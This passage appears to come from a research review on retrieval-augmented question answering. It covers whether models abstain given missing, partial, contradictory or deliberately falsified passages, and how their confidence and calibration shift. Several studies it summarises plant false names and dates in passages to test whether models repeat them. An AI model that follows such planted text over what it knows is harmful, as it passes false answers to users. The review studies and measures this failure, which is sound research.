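Across the three models and two question sets, inviting the models to abstain turned 378 answers based on supportive passages into abstentions, and 173 of those answers had been correct. Even without the invitation, the models abstained on most questions with missing passages, perhaps because the required output format listed "abstain" as one of two possible decisions.

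Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the answer rate with misleading passages by less than four points, and the entire drop came from Phi-4-mini. The average rate for Llama and Qwen was 48% without the instruction and 49% with it. The experiment mainly tested the instruction and is weak evidence about reasoning itself, because the output format that the software enforced for every policy made the models choose between answering and abstaining before they wrote any reasoning.

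The fourth policy asks each question twice, once with the passages and once closed-book. The system abstains if the model is confident in its closed-book answer and the two answers differ. This reduced answers from misleading passages to 13.3%, but it also reduced answers from supportive ones from 79.3% to 33.4%. The policy kept about 32% of the answers that models gave from misleading passages and 42% of those from supportive ones, so it removed bad answers only slightly more often than good ones. For Qwen on Natural Questions, it kept about 20% of both.

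Low closed-book accuracy explains why, since the models correctly answered only 12% of the questions with a misleading version. If a model's closed-book answer is a third, incorrect singer, it will conflict with both the Tami Lynn passage and the Anne Archer one. The policy does nothing when a model has no closed-book answer to compare, as was usually the case for Phi-4-mini on HotpotQA, where it abstained closed-book on 95% of the questions.

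The fifth policy uses a second model, trained to judge whether one text contradicts another, to compare each passage with the closed-book answer. It allowed about as many answers from misleading passages as the fourth policy but kept many more from supportive ones. It fails when the model's memory contains the same error as the passage. In another test with Llama on Natural Questions, Setiawan replaced the closed-book answer with the true one. Llama then abstained on only 1.1% of the questions it could answer from supportive passages, down from 30.5%, and still answered only 6.9% of those with misleading passages. The contradiction check therefore works well on both kinds of passage when it has the true answer, but a system that had that answer wouldn't need to search for it.

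Llama abstained on 58.3% of answerable questions in the degraded condition, even when it had the true answer. Setiawan suspects that the second model treated harmless distractors as contradictions. If so, an ordinary search would cause the same mistake, because it returns many distractors.

### How far the GRAB-RAG results extend

Setiawan ran all three models at reduced precision, which is unlikely to explain a jump from 0% to over 70%. Their small size could matter more, because a larger model has learned more facts against which to check a passage. Nobody has run GRAB-RAG on a frontier model.

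The edits are also artificial. Setiawan inspected 200 of them and judged 13% to be broken, including one in which Indonesia fought a war against the Samuel Adams Brewery instead of the Dutch Empire. Others left traces of the original text, such as a passage that names Linda Warren as the coach who broke a record and then continues "Shula retired". Leaving out the broken edits raised the average answer rate across all five policies from 33.0% to 34.1%, so they do not explain the main result.

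Real articles that make false claims differ from these in ways that could raise or lower the rate. An article whose author believes the false claim will be consistent throughout, which makes the error harder to spot. But it may come from a visibly unreliable site, or appear in the search results next to an accurate one.

### Questions that the passages partly cover

GRAB-RAG doesn't test partial support, because even the prompts in its degraded condition contain the supporting passages. In a sample of 200 of these prompts, Setiawan found only 4% insufficient. The models answered 79.0% of the questions in this condition, almost the same share as with supportive passages.

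*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) tests this more directly in a small pilot. Each question has three parts, and the reference material covers one, two or all of them. One user asks whether migrants to the UK must pay the health surcharge, whether healthcare is then free, and whether their family is covered. One version of the material includes the requirement to pay and the rule that dependants have the same entitlement as the main visa holder, but not what the payment buys. Nothing in that version supports the conclusion that healthcare is free for the whole family, although it is a tempting one to draw.

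There are five such questions, each with six versions of the material. Mohammadi tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small proprietary model from Anthropic, and Llama 3.1 8B five times on every version. A language model then judged each part of the responses separately. A single label of correct, abstained or wrong would not fit a response that answers one part correctly, declines another and invents the third.

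| | Haiku, no instruction | Haiku, told to use only the material | Llama, no instruction | Llama, told to use only the material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncovered parts with an unsupported claim | 71% | 0% | 90% | 6% |
| Covered parts with an added claim | 25% | 2% | 26% | 8% |
| Covered parts left unanswered | 0% | 0% | 1% | 7% |

When the prompt only supplied the material, both models filled most of the gaps. The judge counted every claim that went beyond the material, whether it was invented, like the conclusion about free healthcare, or a correct fact from memory, so these figures are not error rates. Some of those responses would be good under the "answer if you know" standard.

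Adding one sentence that told the models to use only the material and point out any part it didn't cover nearly eliminated the gap-filling. This had no measurable downside for Haiku, but Llama left 7% of the covered parts unanswered. The drop in gap-filling fits the GRAB-RAG results, in which the same Llama model almost never answered questions with missing passages. With similar instructions, Llama 3.1 8B answered under 1% of questions with missing passages, filled about 6% of the gaps in partial ones, and answered 74% of Natural Questions items with a misleading passage. Differences between the tests could explain why the first two figures differ, but the third is clearly much higher.

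Despite the instruction, the models made claims stronger than the material supported. They turned "Many job sites prohibit bots" into an unqualified "no", and presented a language score that most programmes require as the score the student needed. Such a response would pass most abstention tests, because the model was right to answer that part of the question.

Strengthened claims are hard to count. When Mohammadi repeated the scoring with a stronger judge, the share of covered parts with an added claim rose from 2% to 17% for Haiku and from 8% to 19% for Llama. The two judges matched Mohammadi's own labels on only 20 and 22 of 30 parts. Gap-filling, by contrast, was still rare under the stronger judge, which found it in 2% and 9% of uncovered parts. The pilot covers only five questions by one author, so its exact percentages matter less than the size of the fall in gap-filling.

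Partial support takes a different form when a question requires several linked facts. The passages may supply every fact but the last, for example by naming the director of *Parasite* but omitting his birth year, which leaves no part of the final answer available. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) measured the effect by adding the passages for three-step questions one at a time. With two of the three passages, the model almost never answered correctly (a success rate of 0.06), but its confidence, as computed from its output scores, was 0.71. Each relevant passage raised its confidence, whether or not it made the question answerable. After additional training on questions with varying amounts of evidence, the model's confidence at the same point was 0.16. Models can apparently learn to distinguish partial evidence from sufficient evidence, but this model didn't do so without that training.

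A yes-or-no sufficiency label puts all these cases in the same class as passages with no useful information. Zhang and Wu's (2026) Evidence Sufficiency Benchmark, as Mohammadi describes it, instead grades evidence in five levels, one of which is partial support from which the answer can still be inferred. Declining to answer would be too cautious at that level, but not on Mohammadi's own questions, where the gaps leave any answer unsupported. Mohammadi also reports Zhang and Wu's finding that models answer too often when the evidence conflicts.

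### Contradictory passages

Conflicting evidence is an intermediate case between missing and misleading passages. If one article credits Tami Lynn with the song and another credits Anne Archer, a model can detect from the text alone that at least one is wrong. It may be unable to determine which, but the conflict gives it a reason to abstain that the Anne Archer article by itself would not.

*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) tests models on missing and contradictory information. The benchmark has about 2,400 questions whose context is relevant but lacks the detail needed to answer, and 1,500 whose documents contradict each other. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report that uses the benchmark, gives an example of the first kind. The question is whether more people drove alone or shared a car in 2009, but the context gives the number who drove alone in 2009 and the number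 who shared a car in 2015, so the correct response is "unknown". In an example of the second kind, two documents give different names for the same character, and the model should report the conflict.

Ming and colleagues found that even the best models of the time often failed to stay faithful to the context, and that larger models were not necessarily better. *HalluLens* (2025), another hallucination benchmark, summarizes their results and reports a performance gap of 13.6% to 68.4% across chat models, apparently the loss in accuracy when the needed detail is missing. It also notes that models had particular trouble with subtle contradictions.

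That contrasts with GRAB-RAG, where even small models declined nearly every question with missing passages. FaithEval's contexts may be harder to recognise as insufficient, since figures for the wrong year look much more like an answer than an article about another singer does. This would fit Ren and colleagues' finding that models gave up less often when the passages resembled the question more closely. GRAB-RAG's near-zero answer rates are therefore probably a best case for missing information.

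Retrieval returns contradictory evidence for about 25% of open-domain questions, even when the question is unambiguous, according to Liu and colleagues (2025), cited in *ConflictScore* (2026). *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026) tested six open-weight models on biomedical questions and found that reversing the order of a correct and a contradictory document changed their answers. A model that recognised the conflict and abstained would give the same response in either order.

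Fact-checking systems have similar trouble, even though they can choose "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence" as a verdict. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) notes that no system scored above 0.1 on those two classes in the second shared task on AVeriTeC, a fact-checking benchmark. Those systems had to find their own evidence, so the scores reflect search errors as well as a failure to abstain.

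### Sufficient passages and true ones

FaithEval has a third group of about 1,000 questions whose context contradicts common knowledge, for instance by claiming that wood is magnetic. *aiXamine* (2025) explains that a model gets credit on these questions for following the passage. Under that rule, "Anne Archer" would be the correct answer to the question about the song, but GRAB-RAG counts it as a failure.

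The two benchmarks also differ in how often models resisted the false passage. *HalluLens* notes that models in FaithEval often reverted to common sense, whereas only 3% of the answers from misleading passages in GRAB-RAG were correct. The choice of facts probably explains much of this difference, because nearly every model has learned that wood isn't magnetic, but few small models have learned who sang a particular song.

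Both scoring rules are defensible, but GRAB-RAG's fits poorly with its own prompt. Setiawan told the models to use only the passages and to abstain if these did not contain enough information. The article about Anne Archer does contain enough, so a model that followed the instructions exactly would answer with her name, which would be scored as a failure to abstain. Setiawan accepts much of this, describing prompt-based abstention as a check on whether the context is sufficient, not whether it is correct.

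For most of the questions, the models could not make the second check, because they knew few of the answers closed-book and the other four passages did not address the point. A person who had never heard of the song would also have believed the article, unless the edit was clumsy. Without further information, a reader can avoid such errors only by distrusting every passage, and the comparison with closed-book answers came close to that.

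In a minority of cases, the model does seem to have failed to use what it knew. Without a passage, Llama answered about 66 of the 202 Natural Questions items correctly. When given a misleading passage and invited to abstain, it answered only three correctly and abstained on 52. Even if it knew the answers to all 52, at least 11 correct answers became wrong. This is context compliance, in which the retrieved text determines the answer despite what the model knows, though here the prompt had asked for that.

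The 41.6% in GRAB-RAG therefore shouldn't count as evidence that models fail to abstain when context is insufficient. A better sufficiency check could stop a model from inventing a birthplace for Tami Lynn, because the passages don't give one. But a model that names Anne Archer may have checked for sufficiency correctly. To prevent that error, the system needs evidence about whether the article is true, such as a second source, a reason to doubt the publisher, or reliable knowledge of its own.

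## Stated confidence and calibration when passages are added

A model that wrongly names Anne Archer after reading a false article may report that it is 95% sure, or only 40%, and the lower number gives the user a reason to check the answer. Joren and colleagues suggested that models may abstain less with passages because they are more confident, but did not measure confidence in that comparison. Other researchers have measured it directly, mostly in small models. Their results depend on the measure and on whether the passages contained the answer.

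### Ways to measure confidence

A model's decision to answer is weak evidence of its confidence, because it also depends on how sure the model needs to be before it answers. A prompt can lower that requirement without changing the model's confidence. For example, *When to Trust* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied models that retrieve facts from a knowledge graph, and one of its prompts told the model to give its best possible answer even if the information was incomplete or weak. A model with that prompt can hardly abstain, so its reported confidence is the only sign of doubt. The study found that ordinary systems that retrieve from knowledge graphs were severely overconfident.

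The simplest of three common ways to measure confidence is stated confidence, where the model writes a percentage next to its answer. This works with any model, including proprietary ones, but the number is generated text like the rest of the response, and models tend to give high percentages.

In another method, called P(True), the model judges its own answers. Joren and colleagues sampled 20 responses to each question and asked the model five times whether an answer was correct, without showing it the reference answer. They used the judgements to estimate the probability that the answer was right. A related method measures confidence by how often the sampled answers agree, without asking the model to judge them. If the same singer is the answer in 12 of 16 samples, the confidence is 75%.

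Researchers who have access to a model's token probabilities can also use them to measure its confidence. The model assigns a probability to each token it writes, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. Longer answers score lower simply because they have more tokens, so researchers often correct for length. At 0.9 per token, a three-token answer has a probability of 0.73 and a ten-token answer has 0.35.

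Different measures of confidence can move in opposite directions. GPT-4's willingness to answer and its ratings of its own answers did so in the 2023 study by Ren, Wang and colleagues.

### Expected calibration error

A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. The usual measure of how far a model falls short of this is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, usually ten, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were correct:

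ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and N is the total number of answers. An ECE of 0 is perfect, and an ECE of 0.2 means that confidence and accuracy differ by 20 percentage points on average.

In this invented example, a model answers the same 100 questions before and after someone adds useless passages to the prompt:

| | Stated confidence | Answers | Correct |
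|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50% | 50 | 25 |
| Before | 80% | 50 | 35 |
| After | 70% | 50 | 25 |
| After | 95% | 50 | 35 |

Adding passages raises the model's average confidence from 65% to 82.5%, but it answers 60 questions correctly either way. Its expected calibration error (ECE) rises from 0.5 × |0.50 − 0.50| + 0.5 × |0.70 − 0.80| = 0.05 to 0.5 × |0.50 − 0.70| + 0.5 × |0.70 − 0.95| = 0.225.

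The confidence numbers have become misleading, but they rank the answers just as well as before. In both cases, the more confident half of the answers is 70% accurate. Researchers measure this ranking with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and the model in the example scores 0.60 both times.

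Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, so it can rise even when confidence does not. If a model reports 90% confidence for every answer and its accuracy falls from 60% to 30%, its ECE doubles from 0.3 to 0.6. If retrieval instead raises its accuracy from 30% to 45% and it still reports 90%, its ECE falls from 0.6 to 0.45. Researchers therefore have to report average confidence as well as ECE to show whether passages make a model more confident.

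### Extra passages beside a correct one

In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to the invented example. They gave models either one passage that supported the correct answer, or that passage plus two others. The two extra passages were both related to the question but unhelpful, both irrelevant, or both misleading. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro write each type of passage, so they knew what each prompt contained.

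Liu and colleagues reported that average stated confidence rose when they added related or irrelevant passages. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and a version of the same size that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its reasoning model R1. They used questions from Natural Questions and from Bamboogle, a small set of questions that each need two facts. They conclude that more text makes models more certain even when it contains nothing useful.

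However, the correct passage was still in the prompt, so the experiment tests whether useless text inflates confidence in an answer that the model can look up. In the cases that matter for abstention, the prompt doesn't contain the answer.

The rise was probably also small. The paper plots average confidence in a chart, but its ECE figures put a rough limit on the increase. These are averages over four question sets, and the ranges cover different positions of the correct passage in the prompt:

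| ECE | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct passage only | 0.093 | 0.108 |
| With two related passages | 0.139–0.145 | 0.127–0.137 |
| With two irrelevant passages | 0.162–0.164 | 0.116–0.124 |
| With two misleading passages | 0.445–0.525 | 0.462–0.509 |

The difference between average confidence and accuracy cannot exceed the ECE. If the models were already overconfident at every confidence level with the correct passage alone, and adding useless passages did not make them more accurate, then their average confidence cannot have risen by more than their ECE did. On Natural Questions, that limits the increase to about six percentage points for Llama and about three for the DeepSeek model. The increase could have been larger if the models were underconfident to begin with.

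Chance could explain some of these differences. Liu and colleagues give a 95% margin of about 0.035 for ECE on the 800 Natural Questions items and 0.08 on the 150 from Bamboogle. On Natural Questions, Llama's increase from 0.139 to about 0.195 is larger than the margin, but the DeepSeek model's increases are within it.

Misleading passages raised the ECE much more, because accuracy fell while average confidence stayed about the same as with the correct passage alone. One question was which planet an alien character in *The Simpsons* comes from. The answer was Rigel VII in the correct passage, and Blargon-7 and Omicron Persei 8 in the misleading ones. Llama's response mentioned that the passages conflicted, but it still gave Omicron Persei 8 as the answer, with 80% confidence.

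### Passages without the answer

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, tested the case in which none of the passages contains the answer. They used the news questions from RGB, with a Llama model for English and a Qwen model for Chinese, both with around 7 billion parameters. Each prompt contained no passages, ten passages without the answer, or one with the answer and nine without. For the passages without the answer, the researchers chose ones that a search would rank highly.

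They measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a model's confidence and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better. A model that always reported 50% confidence would score 0.25.

| No passages → ten without the answer → one with it and nine without | Llama, English | Qwen, Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, given with the answer | 0.445 → 0.139 → 0.208 | 0.477 → 0.441 → 0.119 |
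| Stated confidence, asked for afterwards | 0.339 → 0.190 → 0.183 | 0.448 → 0.338 → 0.122 |
| Agreement among 16 samples | 0.127 → 0.192 → 0.026 | 0.250 → 0.261 → 0.078 |
| Entropy of the 16 samples | 0.126 → 0.305 → 0.030 | 0.253 → 0.256 → 0.093 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that passages without the answer severely harm calibration. This fits the measures based on repeated sampling, which got worse in nine of ten comparisons, although the changes for Qwen were small. But stated confidence became better calibrated in all eight comparisons, including those with prompts that asked for five guesses. Llama had plenty of room to improve, since its closed-book score of 0.445 was worse than it would have got by always reporting 50%.

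These scores leave out questions the model declined, so a model that declines its most doubtful questions may look better calibrated simply because those questions aren't counted. The improvement in stated confidence could come from this selection, from lower confidence in wrong answers, or from both.

Zhou and colleagues sorted questions by how reliably the model could answer them closed-book, then used the sampling measures to examine the distribution of confidence in each group. Without passages, the model was highly confident on the questions it knew best, though slightly less than its accuracy justified. When it received only distractors, its confidence varied widely within every group, and its accuracy on the best-known questions dropped. Zhou and colleagues call this strong overconfidence. But if the sampled answers to a familiar question now disagree with one another, the model has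 become less certain of that answer. It can still be overconfident if its accuracy has fallen even further.

Abstention changed sharply in the same study. The published rates for Qwen2.5 7B imply these counts for 300 Chinese questions, of which it could usually answer 152 on its own:

| Qwen2.5 7B | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 152 questions it knew, closed-book | 119 | 0 | 33 |
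| 152 questions it knew, ten distractors | 22 | 54 | 76 |
| 148 other questions, closed-book | 1 | 8 | 139 |
| 148 other questions, ten distractors | 10 | 55 | 83 |

Overall, abstention rose from 2.7% to 36.3%, the opposite of what Rashtchian and Juan described. This was an improvement on the questions Qwen didn't know, because it declined more of them and gave fewer wrong answers. On the questions it did know, the distractors made it over-abstain on 54 and more than doubled its wrong answers. Most of this damage isn't visible in the overall figures, because the total number of wrong answers still fell slightly, from 172 to 159.

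When one of the ten passages contained the answer, Qwen answered every question and got 86% right. It evidently could detect whether the answer was there. When no passage contained the answer, it became more cautious but did not reliably use what it had learned in training.

Liu and colleagues' results also suggest that stated confidence can be better calibrated with imperfect retrieval than with none. The researchers compared closed-book answers with answers based on ordinary search results, averaging over the same four question sets. One search method matched keywords, and the other compared the question and the passages by meaning.

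| Average ECE | Closed-book | Keyword search | Search by meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.538 | 0.455 | 0.472 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.576 | 0.463 | 0.517 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 0.563 | 0.418 | 0.429 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 0.682 | 0.520 | 0.548 |

Calibration improved for all four models with both search methods, though it remained very poor. The exception was StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, where calibration got slightly worse in most cases. Liu and colleagues suggest that retrieved text helps a model recall related information and so detect gaps in its knowledge. A simpler explanation is that search results raised accuracy while confidence stayed high, as in the invented case above, where ECE fell from 0.6 to 0.45. But AUROC also rose in seven of the eight comparisons, usually by a few hundredths, so the models' confidence may have become slightly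 better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

The researchers also tested Llama with prompts that contained only unhelpful passages. Its average ECE was 0.258 with related passages and 0.273 with irrelevant ones, both about half its closed-book figure. The prompts may have differed in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive, but it agrees with what Zhou and colleagues found for stated confidence. Calibration was worst with only misleading passages, which clearly supported a false answer, at an ECE of 0.777.

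### Measures taken from samples and token probabilities

If stated confidence is unreliable, a developer might instead use the model's internal scores or the agreement among its sampled answers. *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2025) examines a range of these measures under three kinds of retrieval: one that deliberately returned irrelevant documents, one that always ranked the right document first, and several ordinary search methods. The measures performed inconsistently, and most got worse at predicting whether an answer was correct when the prompt contained documents.

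To find out why, the researchers set out how uncertainty should change when passages are added. They illustrated this with a question about the name of Manchester United's stadium, Old Trafford.

| Answer without passages → with passages | What the passages do | Uncertainty should |
|---|---|---|
| Old Trafford → Old Trafford | Support the answer | Fall |
| Wembley → Wembley | Contradict the answer | Rise |
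| Wembley → Old Trafford | Support the new answer | Fall |
| Old Trafford → Wembley | Contradict the new answer | Rise |
| Any answer → the same answer | Have nothing to do with it | Stay about the same |

These conditions assume that the passages are true and don't contradict one another. Existing measures met only two of the five and violated the other three in most cases. Two of the conditions require uncertainty to fall, so a measure that fell whenever passages were added, regardless of their content, would meet exactly those two. Soudani and colleagues also built a correction that accounts for how the answer changed and how it relates to the passages. This improved the predictions, so the original measures evidently miss that information.

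One reason may be that token probability measures how predictable an answer is from everything in the prompt. A name that appears in a passage is presumably easier to predict than one the model has to recall, whether or not the passage links it to the question. Liu and colleagues point out that these probabilities mix evidence from the passages with the model's parametric memory, and that the two are hard to separate. This would fit the earlier finding from *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* that confidence computed from output scores was high even when a necessary passage was missing.

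Soudani and colleagues agree with Zhou and colleagues that sampling-based measures often become less reliable when passages are added, while stated confidence may become somewhat more reliable. Researchers who each use only one measure could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

### Models that search for themselves

A model that runs its own searches might become more confident simply because it has done some research. *BrowseComp-ZH* (2025) tests models on hard questions that require them to find and combine facts from Chinese websites. DeepSeek-R1's calibration error was 59% without search and 65% with it. *BrowseComp-ZH* reports that this matches the trend in BrowseComp, the OpenAI benchmark it was modelled on. The increase could reflect higher confidence, lower accuracy or both, so on its own it cannot show that searching made the model more confident.

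*The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem in its comparison of three versions of Qwen2.5-3B: one that answered directly, one given instructions for using a tool, and one given extra training in using it. The paper averages each version's stated confidence over only the questions that all three got wrong. Accuracy on these questions is zero for every version, so any change in calibration must come from confidence.

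| Stated confidence on questions that every version got wrong | No tool | Tool, instructions only | Tool, extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, search | 87.9% | 90.1% | 94.8% |
| HotpotQA, search | 85.9% | 91.1% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2024, code | 96.8% | 91.5% | 86.8% |
| AIME 2025, code | 96.8% | 90.4% | 87.9% |
| MATH-500, code | 97.1% | 91.3% | 89.0% |

Search made the model more confident in wrong answers, while a tool for running code made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues attribute this to search returning noisy text that may seem to support an answer, whereas a program gives a definite result or an error message.

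This is the most direct evidence that searching raises confidence when it fails to produce a correct answer. The fairest comparison is between the first two columns, because they use the same model. There the increase was 2.2 points on Natural Questions and 5.2 on HotpotQA. The extra training made the increase larger, but it also changed the model, so search alone may not explain the whole increase. The researchers report that the differences between direct answers and the specially trained version were statistically significant.

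The increase was also small compared with the model's existing overconfidence. Without any tool, the model reported 86–88% confidence in answers that were all wrong, so anyone who relied on its stated confidence would have been badly misled with or without search.

The comparison between tools is less secure because the researchers tested search on factual questions and code on mathematics, so the subject could explain part of the difference. When the model had only instructions for using the code tool, its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 12.2% to 4.4%, so its confidence may have fallen because its programs kept failing. The search set-up they followed also uses a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which is much tidier than the live web.

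*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, by Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), seems at first to contradict these results. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged confidence correctly 48.7% of the time without search and 89.3% with it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 45.0% to 88.3%. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that access to information may matter more for calibration than longer reasoning.

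However, the models were judging how confident climate scientists were, not how confident they should be in their own answers. The researchers took 300 statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which label many findings as having low, medium, high or very high confidence. They removed the label from each statement and asked the model to restore it. The reports are public and print the label at the end of the sentence, so a model with search could find the original. The experiment shows that search helps a model report published expert confidence, but it doesn't test whether the model knows when its own answer is likely to be wrong.

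### Adding a sufficiency label to confidence

A poorly calibrated confidence score can still be useful if a developer sets a suitable threshold. In selective generation, software withholds any answer whose score is below the threshold. Raising the threshold usually makes the remaining answers more accurate but lowers coverage, the share of questions that receive an answer.

Joren and colleagues used this method to test whether knowing that the context is sufficient adds anything to a model's own confidence. For the open-weight Gemma 2 27B, they measured confidence with P(True). That takes many queries, which would have been too expensive with the proprietary models, so they asked those models for their two most likely answers with a probability for each, and kept the more probable one. FLAMe, a smaller Google model, labeled whether the context was sufficient.

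They then fitted a logistic regression that combines the two signals into one estimate of the risk of a wrong answer. They compared the accuracy of the remaining answers with the accuracy achieved using confidence alone, at the same coverage.

The combined score matched or beat confidence alone in every setting. The largest gains were on HotpotQA, where accuracy among answered questions improved by more than 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro at around 70% coverage, and by more than 10% for Gemma when the system answered only the questions with the best scores. On MuSiQue, the regression gave the label a weight of zero for Gemma, so both methods produced identical results.

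Where the sufficiency label helped, the model's confidence did not fully reflect whether the passages were sufficient. Suppose a model reports 80% confidence on two groups of questions, but is right 85% of the time when the context is sufficient and 50% of the time when it isn't. The label separates the two groups, which the model's confidence alone can't do. If the model had already lowered its confidence enough when the context was insufficient, the label would have added nothing.

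Joren and colleagues attribute the zero weight for Gemma on MuSiQue to Gemma's accuracy there, which was so low (18.4%) that its confidence alone predicted most of the predictable errors. This is more likely than the alternative explanation that Gemma's confidence already reflected whether the passages contained the necessary facts. Gemma got most of these questions wrong even with sufficient context, so knowing that the context was sufficient would not help much in predicting whether an answer was wrong.

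The label may also have been less accurate on MuSiQue. FLAMe can read only short texts, so the researchers split the passages into chunks of 1,600 tokens and called the context sufficient if any single chunk was. If the facts needed to answer a MuSiQue question were spread across chunks, every chunk would look insufficient even though the full set of passages was sufficient. HotpotQA's retrieved texts were shorter, which may partly explain why the label was more useful there.

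The experiment shows that these models' confidence was only partly sensitive to whether the passages could support an answer. A model with that weakness could answer too readily from insufficient passages even if the passages had not raised its confidence. The experiment does not compare confidence with and without passages, so it cannot show that retrieval raised it.

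## Explanation: retrieved text overrides the model's own doubt

Adding passages does not consistently raise a model's measured confidence, so confidence is at best part of the reason that some models stop abstaining. Another explanation is that the text in the prompt takes precedence over whatever the model would have done without it. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, call this context compliance and describe it by comparing two probabilities:

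- P(answer | question) is the probability that the model gives a particular answer closed-book.
- P(answer | question, passages) is the probability that it gives the same answer with the passages in the prompt.

A model is compliant when the passages determine its answer even though it would have favored a different one closed-book.

"I don't know" is also a possible response, so the same comparison applies to abstention. The probabilities below are invented. They are for the question "Who sang 'I'm Gonna Run Away from You'?" The false article credits the song to Anne Archer instead of Tami Lynn.

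| Response | Closed-book | With the false article |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 70% | 20% |
| Tami Lynn | 10% | 5% |
| Anne Archer | 0% | 70% |
| Another singer | 20% | 5% |

The article adds 70 points to Anne Archer, of which 50 come from abstention and 20 from other answers. Strictly, only the 20 points fit the definition, because a model that would have abstained has no answer for the article to contradict. Using compliance to explain lost abstentions requires the further claim that a passage can override doubt as well as an answer. Written out, the explanation has four premises:

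1. The model would have declined the question closed-book.
2. A passage on the topic contains a candidate answer, such as a name or date of the right kind.
3. The model treats the passage's presence in the prompt as a sign that it is relevant.
4. The candidate replaces the abstention.

### Tests with false passages

Chen and colleagues tested compliance mainly on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the harshest test, they took 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions, and supplied the most common misconception as the only context, such as the claim that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. With a standard RAG prompt, only 15.0% of the answers were correct.

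Accuracy rose to 62.0% when the prompt told the model to state the answer implied by the context, state its own answer, compare the two and resolve any conflict. The model evidently had enough knowledge to reject many of the misconceptions it had accepted. However, the researchers did not ask these questions without the context, so it is unclear how many of the errors the context caused. The 85% of responses to the standard prompt that were not scored as correct may include hedges and refusals, because the scoring only separated correct responses from the rest.

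For a larger test, the researchers had Gemini edit the passages for 2,250 questions and claims in one of four ways. They compared the standard prompt with one that told the model to override context that conflicts with well-established facts.

| Correct answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Closed-book | Standard RAG | Told to override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped names | 43.7% | 58.4% | 79.3% |
| Logical contradictions | 40.7% | 56.0% | 75.4% |
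| Shifted dates | 50.0% | 68.8% | 70.0% |
| Distracting evidence | 44.4% | 68.8% | 69.2% |
| Average | 44.7% | 63.0% | 73.5% |

Standard RAG scored 84.9% with the original passages, so the edits lowered its score by about 22 points. The override instruction recovered roughly half of that loss. Nearly all of the recovery came from swapped names and logical contradictions, where the false claim is easy to isolate.

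The closed-book scores complicate this result. Accuracy was 18 points higher even with the edited passages than with no passages, probably because many edits left other evidence for the true answer in place, as Chen and colleagues suggest. The model could therefore avoid an error by reading the rest of the passage, without using its memory. Some of the wrong answers must also be errors that the model would have made anyway.

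The study supports the claim that false text can override what a model knows, but it provides little evidence about abstention, which the researchers did not measure. The passages were also adversarial, so the scores don't indicate how often an ordinary search has this effect. When the researchers asked for the model's own answer, the model could already see the context, which may have influenced that answer. They acknowledge that this is not a true closed-book answer, and that they use the two probabilities as a conceptual framework without calculating them.

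### Evidence for the premises

This explanation applies only when a model would have declined to answer without retrieved text, and some models seldom decline. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, asked Qwen3-1.7B 784 factual questions without passages. On 153 obscure questions about events before its training cutoff, the model gave about 102 wrong answers and never declined. All 147 of its refusals were on questions about later events, and nearly all of those questions mention a year. The model seems to decline mostly when a date looks too recent, so a passage about older facts would have no abstention to override.

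Misleading passages contain a candidate answer by design, and in Setiawan's GRAB-RAG, 63% of the answers given with such passages repeated the planted name or date. Ordinary search results can contain one too, as when a small model read that Adam McKay was attached to a film and named him as its director. But in Mohammadi's pilot, two models filled most of the gaps in incomplete reference material even though it contained no answer for them to copy. To find out how much of the effect depends on candidates, researchers could check how many of the wrong answers that replace abstentions appear in the passages.

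It is less clear whether models treat supplied text as relevant simply because it is there. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) cites work by Cheng and colleagues (2024) in which six models disregarded an answer they knew in over 60% of cases when the prompt contained context, whether or not it was relevant. Yet when Ren, Wang and colleagues supplied random passages, models mostly declined to answer. If models treated every supplied passage as relevant, they should have tried to answer from these too.

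These results could be reconciled if supplying any text makes a model rely less on its memory, and the match between text and question then determines whether it answers or declines. A direct test of whether the model's belief about why a passage is there matters, apart from the passage's content, would give it the same passage twice, described once as the best search result for the question and once as a page chosen at random. If the description changes how often the model answers, that belief matters.

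The strongest evidence against the last premise, that a candidate answer replaces the abstention, comes from the Minecraft questions in *DeclineCraft*. Thakur and colleagues tested 27 models in 40 configurations, and a single search significantly raised the rate of correct abstention in 38 of those configurations. The older wiki pages it returned probably contained tempting candidates, such as the values for iron and diamond horse armor when the question was about copper, but most models evidently did not just pick one.

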